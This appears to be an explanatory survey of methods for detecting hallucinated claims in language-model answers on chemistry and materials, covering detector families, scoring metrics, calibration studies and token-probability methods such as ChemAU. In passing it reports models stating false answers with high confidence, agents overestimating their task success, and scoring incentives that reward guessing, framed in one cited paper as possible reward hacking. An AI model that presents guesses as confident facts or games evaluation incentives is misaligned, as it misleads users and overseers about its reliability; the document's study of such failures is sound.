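# Detecting unsupported claims in language-model answers about chemistry and materials

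## What counts as an unsupported claim and how detectors are scored

An unsupported claim is a statement that is false or has no evidence behind it. Large language models sometimes make such claims when answering questions about molecules and materials, and the research literature usually calls them hallucinations. A detector is any procedure that scores or flags claims as likely to be wrong. Most detectors belong to one of three families. Confidence methods use the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Agreement methods compare repeated answers from one model, or answers from several models. Grounding methods check the claim against something outside the model: a database record, a molecular structure or a document.

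Sotorasib, a lung-cancer drug that reached the US market in 2021, has the molecular formula C₃₀H₃₀F₂N₆O₃. A model might correctly explain which mutated protein the drug blocks but give the formula as C₃₀H₂₈F₂N₆O₃, which is missing two hydrogen atoms. Nothing in the answer reveals the error, because the elements are right, the atom counts obey the rules of valence, and the molar mass changes by only about 0.4%, from 560.6 to 558.6 grams per mole. A chemist would have to look up the compound or count the atoms in its structure to find the mistake, and the correct pharmacology gives little reason to check. Anyone who used the formula to find the drug in a mass spectrum would look two mass units too low.

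This wrong formula is a made-up example, but errors like it are common. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, put 528 prompts to four models and found that 22% of the molecular formulas in the models' answers were wrong. The models failed most often on recent drugs, such as sotorasib.

### Four kinds of error under one name

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then widened it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one, and the word now covers at least four different failures.

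The wrong formula for sotorasib is a false fact: it disagrees with the world, whatever text the model had in front of it.

A claim can also contradict a source that the user supplied. Suppose a paper reports a melting point of 157 °C for a less common crystal form of paracetamol, and a model asked to summarise it writes 169 °C, the value for the ordinary form. The summary misreports the paper, even though 169 °C is correct for most paracetamol. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an everyday example: the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

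Other claims have no source to back them. A model summarising a synthesis may add that the chemists worked under nitrogen, which may be true but is not in the paper. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that such additions are often accurate. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, judges them against the training data, so a statement that was true at training time but is now out of date does not count as a hallucination. This is reasonable for studying models, but a chemist who needs the currently accepted value still has a wrong number.

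Finally, a model can reach a right answer through a false step. For example, it may correctly answer that a compound dissolves in sodium hydroxide solution after reasoning that the molecule contains a carboxylic acid, when it actually contains a phenol. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) checked the functional groups (small clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule reacts) that four released models named in their written reasoning. Even the most faithful model fabricated about 14% of its claims.

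An admission of doubt belongs in none of these groups. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that "hallucination" should cover only confident errors, because a confident error, unlike "I don't know", gives the reader no warning. Of the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Declining to answer, or withholding an answer that a detector flags, is called abstention.

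### What each family can detect

| Kind of error | Confidence | Agreement | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | If confidence drops when the model is wrong | If the wrong answer varies | If a matching record exists |
| Contradicts the supplied source | Rarely, since the model may be sure of the outside fact | If only some samples follow the source | Yes, by comparison with the source |
| No source backs it | Weakly | If the addition comes and goes between samples | Yes for a supplied document; a failed literature search proves less |
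| False step, right answer | If it scores each step | If it compares steps as well as final answers | If the step is about something checkable, such as the structure |

Detectors often do worse in practice than these limits in principle imply. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using general-knowledge questions. The seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average suspicion score, 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, to answers in which the model admitted doubt. Confident errors scored 0.54 or 0.43, depending on the type. A detector can therefore be rated highly for flagging admissions of doubt that any reader would notice.

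Kim and colleagues distinguish the two types of confident error by asking the question again in about ten different wordings. If the model gives the right answer to any of them, it can reach the fact, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If it never does, they call the error a confabulation. About 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, and nearly all the rest became admissions of doubt. The detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained. The confabulation figures are upper bounds, because the model could still give the right answer to a wording that wasn't tried.

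Chemistry shows a similar division. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, ran 816 questions five times through OpenAI's o3-mini, at the time a strong reasoning model (a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering). It got 33% of the questions right every time, 29% never, and 38% in some runs but not others. Agreement methods have a good chance of catching the errors in the last group. When the model never gets a question right, these methods can catch the error if its wrong answers differ between runs, but if it repeats the same wrong answer, they count the agreement as support. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, has the same limit.

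Grounding does not depend on the model's uncertainty, and it can supply the correct value as well as flag the claim. It requires a record about the same thing as the claim, and ensuring that the two match is surprisingly difficult in chemistry.

### What is particular to molecules and materials

A compound can have many names. Aspirin is also called acetylsalicylic acid and 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, and chemists' software usually stores it as a SMILES string, which writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. In `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, the letters are atoms, `=` is a double bond, brackets mark branches, lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring, and the paired digits show where the ring closes. Starting from the other end gives `O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which is also a valid string for aspirin. A program that compares the raw text would mark a correct answer wrong, and an agreement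 method would report a false disagreement. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, therefore convert every string to one standard form before comparing. Runcie and colleagues accept any systematic name that a name-reading program converts to the right structure.

Whether a model answers correctly also depends on how the question identifies the molecule. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked seven open models about 896 approved drugs. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised in chemistry, gave the correct medical use for 38.8% of the drugs when given the common name and 2.1% when given the SMILES string. It did better with SMILES when asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring, answering 94.6% correctly compared with 76.7% by name. Failure to recognise the molecule does not explain the low score on medical use, because for 62 drugs the model could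 produce the name from the SMILES string, yet it gave the right use for only 3.2% of them when given only the string. The seven models are from older generations, and stronger ones may have closed some of the gap. Still, a detector's success on questions with drug names does not establish that it works on questions with SMILES.

Chemical formulas are ambiguous in a different way for materials, because one composition can crystallise in several forms. Titanium dioxide occurs as rutile and as anatase, which have different space groups (the standard classes of crystal symmetry). When Polat and colleagues had a program look up rutile by its formula, the database returned the most stable entry for that formula, which has space group 141, while rutile has space group 136. A checker that relied on this lookup would mark a correct answer as wrong.

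The correct value of a property can also depend on how it was measured or computed. Polat and colleagues first checked the models' answers for band gaps, the energy that determines whether a solid conducts electricity, against computed values from a database. The check flagged 116 errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values, which the database's computational method underestimates by one to two electronvolts. Once the graders accepted either measured or computed values, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

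The CAS registry, the largest in chemistry, lists over 290 million substances and gains about 15,000 a day, according to Anthropic's June 2026 article *Making Claude a chemist*. Few of these substances can appear often in a model's training text, and error rates rise as compounds get rarer.

### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the detector flags. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a detector flags 30, including 15 of the wrong ones. Precision is 15 out of 30, or 50%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The other 15 flags fell on the 80 correct claims, so the false-alarm rate is 15 out of 80, or 18.75%.

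Now give the same detector a better model, with only 5 wrong answers in 100. At the same recall it catches 3.75 of them on average. At the same false-alarm rate it also flags 17.8 of the 95 right answers. Precision drops to 3.75 out of 21.6, about 17%, although nothing about the detector has changed. In general, with error rate *e*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *re* / (*re* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

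The formula error rates that Polat and colleagues measured give an idea of the range across models. The last column shows how the example detector would perform at each model's error rate.

| Model | Formulas wrong, of those given | Precision of the example detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 77% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 4% |

Low precision wastes a reader's time. It does more damage when a system rewrites every flagged answer, because rewriting a correct answer that was flagged by mistake can introduce an error.

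Precision and recall both depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example detector, which gives only a yes-or-no flag, has an AUROC of 0.78 whether 20 answers are wrong or 5. Readers therefore cannot tell from AUROC alone how many false alarms a user would face.

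Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When it is perfect, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If 60 of 100 answers have 95% confidence and 54 of them are right, the gap is 5 points. If the other 40 have 80% confidence and 26 are right, the gap is 15 points. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

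A detector can have a low ECE and still fail to separate wrong answers from right ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Similar averages for confidence and accuracy can also hide poor calibration. In the study by Polat and colleagues, models stated 87% confidence on average and were right 83% of the time, a difference of 0.04, but the ECE was 0.139. The ECE can exceed that difference only if overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others partly cancelled out in the averages.

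Abstention complicates all of these scores. Error given commitment is the share of wrong answers among those in which the model commits to a checkable value, so a model can lower it by committing less often. In the same study, a program could extract a value from only 54% of the models' answers about space groups, but 94% of those answers were right. For formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is relative to its elements, the models gave a value in 92% of answers, and 69% of those were right. Counted over all questions, the models were right on roughly 63% of formation energies and 51% of space groups. A more accurate model also does not necessarily abstain more readily. The trade magazine R&D World reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than its predecessor on a general-knowledge test and had a 6% higher hallucination rate.

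### How often current models err

In 2025, the reasoning models that Runcie and colleagues tested answered 50–57% of questions correctly without tools, while the non-reasoning models answered 3–7%. The best models now do much better on basic questions of this kind. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 800 tool-free questions about molecules written as SMILES, such as the molecular weight or the number of rings. Claude Fable 5 averaged 96.4%, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions Fable refused. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.5%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 48.8%. Accuracy also varied by question type. GPT-5.5 counted hydrogen-bond donors without a mistake but got the number of rotatable bonds right 70% of the time.

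Models make far more errors on harder questions. Hu and colleagues wrote 203 free-answer problems, mostly in organic chemistry, that a database search cannot solve. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten models they tested, scored 27.8%, while human experts scored 36.3%. Those models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 69% on a different test, Organic Chemistry v2, compared with 66% for the best earlier Claude model (*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

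Language models are even worse at judging laboratory outcomes. Wang and colleagues also asked them whether particular reactions from the team's own laboratory had succeeded. A simple statistical model beat every language model in seven of eight reaction classes, and no language model did significantly better than chance at picking the catalyst that worked, though that test had only 95 pairs. Because the experiments were private, a grounding method limited to public databases would have had no record to check those predictions against.

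## Stated confidence on the ChemBench questions

The simplest way to look for an unsupported claim is to ask the model how sure it is. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tried this on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions with known answers that they built to compare language models with chemists.

ChemBench has 2,788 question–answer pairs. The team produced 1,039 of them by hand, from sources such as university exams, and 1,749 partly by program, often from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides its contributor reviewed each question. Most (2,544) are multiple choice, and the other 244 need a free answer. Because running a model on the full set is expensive, the team also picked a varied subset of 236 questions and surveyed 19 chemists on it. Although the chemists could use tools such as web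 search for some of the questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. But it correctly predicted the number of signals in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum only 22% of the time, although it had to work from a SMILES string while the chemists saw a drawing.

ChemBench scores only the text that a system returns. Many commercial models do not give users their token probabilities, which they assign to each piece of text as they write. In a system that combines a model with tools, such as the literature-searching PaperQA2, those probabilities apply to one component and may be a poor guide to the final answer. Mirza and colleagues therefore had to get confidence estimates as text too.

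The team gave some of the top models each question, with any answer options, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they would answer correctly. The prompt did not include an answer to judge, so the rating is closer to a forecast of success than to a check on a particular claim. A rating of 4 has no agreed meaning as a probability, so the team looked at whether the share of correct answers rose from each rating to the next.

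For some models, stated confidence had no meaningful relationship to correctness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings tracked correctness better than the other models' on average, while GPT-4's were badly misleading on questions about the safety of compounds. GPT-4 gave a rating of 1.0 to the one safety question it got right and 4.0 to the six it got wrong. Used to detect wrong answers, these ratings would have an AUROC of at most 0.08, far worse than guessing, though with only one right answer the figure could easily be due to chance. On questions about hazard pictograms, the standard warning symbols on chemical labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings averaged 2.0 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong, a difference too small to be useful. Yet GPT-4 correctly answered 71% of a sample of questions from a German certification exam on hazardous chemicals, compared with 3% for the human experts. A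 model can evidently score well on an exam in a field even if its confidence ratings don't show which of its other answers in that field are wrong.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, so the ratings show how older models behaved.

### Calibration studies from 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested later models, though none of them used the ChemBench questions.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. None of the categories is science. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole-number probability from 0 to 100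 that it was right, and explained that 25 means a random guess among four options. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

The study's main measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guesses at random, is right 25% of the time and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than that.

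The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as well-calibrated confidence. For a fairer comparison, the fourth column below gives the score each model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For a model with accuracy *a*, this score is *a*(1 − *a*).

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
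| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored much better than it would have by stating the same confidence for every question, so its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro varied its confidence but scored no better overall than it would have with a constant value. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better with a constant value. The human comparison is based on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

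*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including 995 multiple-choice science questions from SciQ. Across all six sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On SciQ, however, they were right 91–98% of the time and slightly underconfident, apart from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The overconfidence came from harder material, such as logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test.

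The team built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. It asks for the age at which an American of a given sex and current age will die, and for the probability that the estimate falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables provide the actual probability. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, compared with an actual 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, compared with an actual 92.0%. Confidence changed less than accuracy as the questions got harder, a pattern psychologists have long known in people as the hard–easy effect. The five reasoning models did much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Some of the five quoted specific values from the life tables, so memory probably helped, but the hard–easy effect remained when the team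 removed answers that showed signs of such recall.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer a question, usually before they attempted it. Two of the six question sets involve science: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and SciCode, which asks for scientific programs. To get a graded score, Moran and Whiting asked a typical model for each set 20 times and counted how often it said yes. The AUROC of this score was 0.63 for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 70B on SciCode. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 over all six sets.

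The average yes-or-no verdict of all the models predicted a given model's success about as well as that model's own verdict, or better. Moran and Whiting conclude that the verdicts mostly reflect how hard a question looks, which is similar across models, and reveal little about each model's particular gaps. If that holds in chemistry, the verdicts will miss errors on questions that look easy. For example, a request for a drug's molecular formula looks much the same whether the drug is as familiar as aspirin or as new as sotorasib.

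Mathematics seemed to be an exception because the reasoning models were solving the problems while they answered the question about confidence, so their stated confidence was based on an attempt they had just made. The AUROC figures above come from older models that were forecasting their success, so a current model that states its confidence after working out an answer may well do better.

### Whether newer and larger models are better calibrated

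In ConfidenceBench, larger models usually had lower (better) Brier scores. Each Claude Opus model scored better than the smaller Sonnet model of its generation, and the large Gemini models scored better than the small ones. More reasoning also helped, up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. At low effort, it did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano (0.133).

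Newer models are often better calibrated, but not always. Claude Opus's Brier score improved with every version from 4.1 to 4.6, but its ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.141 before falling to 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the study and the worst calibrated. Michael and colleagues showed models a set of answers, about half of them deliberately false, and asked how likely each was to be right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 60% confidence and its successor, Sonnet 4, averaged 96%, although only 52% of the answers were correct.

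Forecasting results are another reason not to judge a model's calibration by its release date. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120, while GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting had the worst, 0.395, though its accuracy was only four points lower than Claude's.

None of these studies includes the strongest models from the second half of 2026. The most recent figure for chemistry is the ECE of 0.139 that Polat and colleagues measured on a group of models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

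### Why a model can sound sure when it is guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains both how errors arise and why models don't express uncertainty.

The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose someone uses the model to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

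error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't sort true from false for a person whose birthday it has never seen, and it will make errors even if its training text contained none. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once in the text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Melting points of obscure compounds are probably similar. Molecular formulas are less so, because a model that knows the structure can work out the formula.

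Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, which is always more than zero. If a test deducted *L* points for each error, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

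In the journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same team tested whether models follow such a rule when told about it. They put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated in each prompt how much credit an abstention would earn. The models abstained more often as the credit rose, but not often enough. At the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

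This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not fully why they state high confidence in the answer. A test that counts only right answers ignores stated confidence, so it gives developers no reason to make it accurate. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper he co-wrote, argues that treating "I don't know" as an error destroys calibration. Human feedback may raise confidence further, since the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A model may also tend to defend what it has already committed to, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests for agents that rate their own actions.

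In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) offer what they call a structural rebuttal to the idea that hallucination is a by-product of scoring that better benchmarks and rewards could fix. The pretraining half of the argument by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on incentives either, so the two sides disagree about how much a change of scoring would achieve. One result from the previous section supports the incentive explanation, at least for the failure to admit doubt. When Kim and colleagues used a prompt that allowed two small models to say "I don't know", most confabulations turned into admissions of doubt, so the models must already have been able to express it. But the prompt gave them no new knowledge, and nobody has yet shown how much retraining under different scoring would help. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and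 colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes without separating them by experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Confidence that is too high can still be useful. Suppose a model gives half its answers 95% confidence and is right on 70% of them, and gives the rest 80% and is right on 40%. Someone with a set of questions whose answers are known can measure these accuracies and recalibrate the model's confidence, reading 95% as 70% and 80% as 40%. The ECE on those questions falls to zero, and a user can set a sensible threshold for abstention. The AUROC doesn't change, because the answers stay in the same order.

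Now suppose the model is right on 55% of its answers at both levels. Recalibration would change every rating to 55%, which doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came close to this in ConfidenceBench, where its accuracy hardly changed with its stated confidence. The coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) were similar. After finishing their tasks, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, but their actual rate was 35%. Recalibration could easily correct the average, but the ratings for successes and failures overlapped almost completely.

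Even when the ranking is good, the correction has to be based on similar questions. The table compares average confidence with accuracy for four of the models Michael and colleagues tested, on the science questions and on 86 of the logic puzzles.

| Model | Science: stated | Science: right | Logic: stated | Logic: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 97% | 86% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 95% | 90% | 38% |
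| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 97% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

A correction fitted to GPT-4o's science answers would raise its stated confidence by about 5 points, while one fitted to the logic puzzles would lower it by about 50. Chemistry questions vary at least as much, from textbook facts to spectra. A laboratory that wanted to rely on a model's stated confidence would first have to check some of the model's answers to each kind of question the laboratory asks, and do so again whenever it changed models.

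## Token probabilities as a sign of error in crystal properties and chemistry problems

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Low probabilities for the picked tokens mean that the model could easily have written something else, which may be a sign of error. The model computes these probabilities as it writes the answer, so reading them requires no extra question or second answer. A model's stated confidence, by contrast, is itself generated text and can be as wrong as the answer.

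### From probabilities to a score

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. It is 0 for a token the model was certain to write, 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its NLL is the sum of theirs. Because every extra token lowers the product, long answers look worse than short ones even when they are equally good. Detectors therefore usually take the average over the *n* tokens:

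mean NLL = −(1/*n*) (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

Averaging over a whole answer causes a different problem, because most of the tokens are not part of a claim. Suppose a model predicts the formation energy of a crystal and writes `{"formation_energy_per_atom": -3.25}`, in electronvolts (eV) per atom. In this example, the number takes four tokens, and the other twelve are labels and punctuation with an NLL of about 0.001 each. The table compares a crystal for which the model gives the 3 a fairly high probability with one for which it does not.

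| Token | Probability, fairly sure | NLL | Probability, unsure | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| **Mean, up to the decimal point** | | **0.042** | | **0.238** |
| **Mean, whole number** | | **0.434** | | **0.581** |
| **Mean, whole answer** | | **0.109** | | **0.146** |

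The whole-answer score rises by only a third, although the model's probability for the most important digit falls from 90% to 50%. A mean NLL of 0.146 corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%, which looks reassuring. If the model had put the number at the end of a long explanation, the two scores would be almost the same.

Some methods that use token probabilities to detect errors give more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning. They delete a token, use a separate language model to measure how similar the shortened sentence is to the original, and give the token a high weight if the meaning has changed. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *ChemAU* that this works badly in chemistry. The similarity model they tried rated sentences with quite different chemical content as nearly identical because it had been trained mostly on everyday text.

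### Formation energies of crystals

A predicted number is easier to handle because a program can find the tokens that matter. In *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction*, Ozawa, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) tested whether the NLL of those tokens indicates how far off the number is. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 125,800 inorganic crystals to predict formation energy and, separately, band gap. The values came from the Materials Project, a database of computed properties. The test set was about 10,300 other crystals from the same database.

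The team described each crystal in five ways, from the chemical formula alone to a full written description or a file of atomic coordinates. The models always wrote the most probable token and gave the answer in a fixed format like the one above.

For the confidence score, Ozawa and colleagues averaged the NLL only over the tokens of the integer part, including the sign and the decimal point (in −3.25, the minus sign, the 3 and the point). They left out the digits after the point because these have many more candidates. Llama 3 models can write up to three digits as one token, so a token after the point has hundreds of alternatives, and its probability will often be low even if the prediction is good. If a model splits its probability between −3.25 and −3.26, it has made no serious error, but the low probability of "25" would raise the average NLL.

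Before fine-tuning, an answer's negative log-likelihood (NLL) had no meaningful relationship to its error, and many answers with a low NLL were far off. The average error ranged from 1.5 to 34 eV per atom, depending on the model and the description. When the description gave more than the formula in words, the 1B model wrote values near zero for many crystals. Its probabilities reflected patterns from general text and had little to do with the material.

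After fine-tuning, the average error fell to between 0.12 and 0.50 eV per atom, and predictions with a lower NLL tended to have smaller errors. Ozawa and colleagues call this tendency "visually apparent" in their scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. When they discarded predictions with an NLL above a threshold, the average error of the rest fell as they lowered the threshold. This held for both models, with short and long descriptions. The relation looked less clear for the 1B model with full descriptions, where scores spread more widely and larger errors appeared.

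It makes sense that fine-tuning would help, because training minimises the mean NLL of the correct answer, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each digit is right. This only applies to crystals like those in the training set, though, and the test crystals came from the same source. The team also explored thresholds on the test data, so a user would need to choose a threshold on separate crystals and then check how well it works.

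The average error can also fall if a score catches a few very wrong answers but ranks the rest at random. For the 8B model given only formulas, the mean error was 0.164 eV per atom, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.429, so a few predictions must have been very wrong.

The choice of tokens mattered. When the team averaged over all the tokens in the number, the error rose again at the lowest thresholds, so the most confident predictions were not the most accurate. But a score based only on the integer part can miss large errors. A model that writes −3.25 when the true value is −3.75 has the integer part right, yet its error is three times the 8B model's average error with formulas. The score can also flag accurate predictions near a whole number. If a model is split between −2.99 and −3.01, it will give the 2 and the 3 about 50% each, even though the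 two values are nearly the same.

A specialised program is the better choice for anyone who just wants formation energies. CGCNN, a neural network that takes the crystal structure directly as input, had an average error of 0.042 eV per atom and processed the test set in about a minute, while the language models took 2 to 16 hours.

### Doubtful steps in chemistry problems

Many chemistry problems take several steps, and an early error makes the later results wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model calculating the number of moles in 80 grams of yellow prussiate of potash. The model identifies the compound as potassium ferricyanide, K₃[Fe(CN)₆], calculates a molar mass of 329.24 grams per mole, and arrives at 0.243 moles. The compound is potassium ferrocyanide, K₄[Fe(CN)₆], which has a fourth potassium atom, and the correct answer for the anhydrous salt is 0.217 moles.

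The wrong name appears in all three steps, and its probability rises from 0.72 to 0.81 and then to 1.0 because the model is more likely to repeat a name that is already in the text. A detector that used only the probability from the last step would therefore miss the error.

ChemAU therefore scores each step separately and is stricter with early ones. For step *i* of *L*, the score is

*U*ᵢ = max(−ln *p*) + *α*(*L* − *i*),

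where the maximum runs over the tokens in the step. It depends on the least probable token, so filler words cannot dilute it. The second term makes an early step more likely to exceed the threshold. The values of *α* and the threshold in the paper's appendix, −0.08 and −1.5, don't fit this formula, because nearly every step would exceed −1.5. They do make sense with both signs reversed. In that case the system flags the last step if any token has a probability below 22%, and the first of ten steps if any token is below 46%. The name in the example, at 0.72, would not have triggered a flag by itself, so some other token in that step would have had to be less probable.

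The system checks the steps in order. When it reaches a doubtful one, it splits the step into single facts and passes them to a small specialist model, which Liu and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on chemical knowledge. The specialist model supplies corrections, and the general model rewrites the rest of the solution from that point.

The team tested this with three general models on the multiple-choice chemistry questions in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The table gives each model's accuracy without ChemAU.

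| Question set | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | Specialist alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 20.4% | 19.4% | 22.6% | 6.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.4% | 36.9% | 49.6% | 11.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 15.5% | 13.8% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

ChemAU improved accuracy for every model on every set. The largest gain that Liu and colleagues quote is for Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, from 27.4% to 53.6%, which is higher than the 14B model's accuracy on its own. They also compared ChemAU with retrieval, which fetches related text for the whole question at once. They say retrieval made the models worse, though their figures imply that it slightly improved Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, to about 31%.

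Three further comparisons help show where the gains came from. Accuracy was up to about 15 points lower when the general model retried each doubtful step itself instead of using the specialist. Sending the specialist the whole solution instead of one doubtful step lowered accuracy by 10 points on average. Dropping the position term from the score lowered it by up to 9.7 points. That drop may reflect only nine questions, because the GPQA accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 93, and nine of 93 is 9.7%.

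Liu and colleagues measured only the accuracy of final answers, not how many flagged steps were wrong or how many wrong steps the detector missed, so its precision and recall are unknown. Comparing it with a version that consulted the specialist at random steps would show how much the score contributes. The three starting models were also weak, and all did worse on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The detector's precision would probably be lower with a stronger model.

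### Why a probable answer can be false

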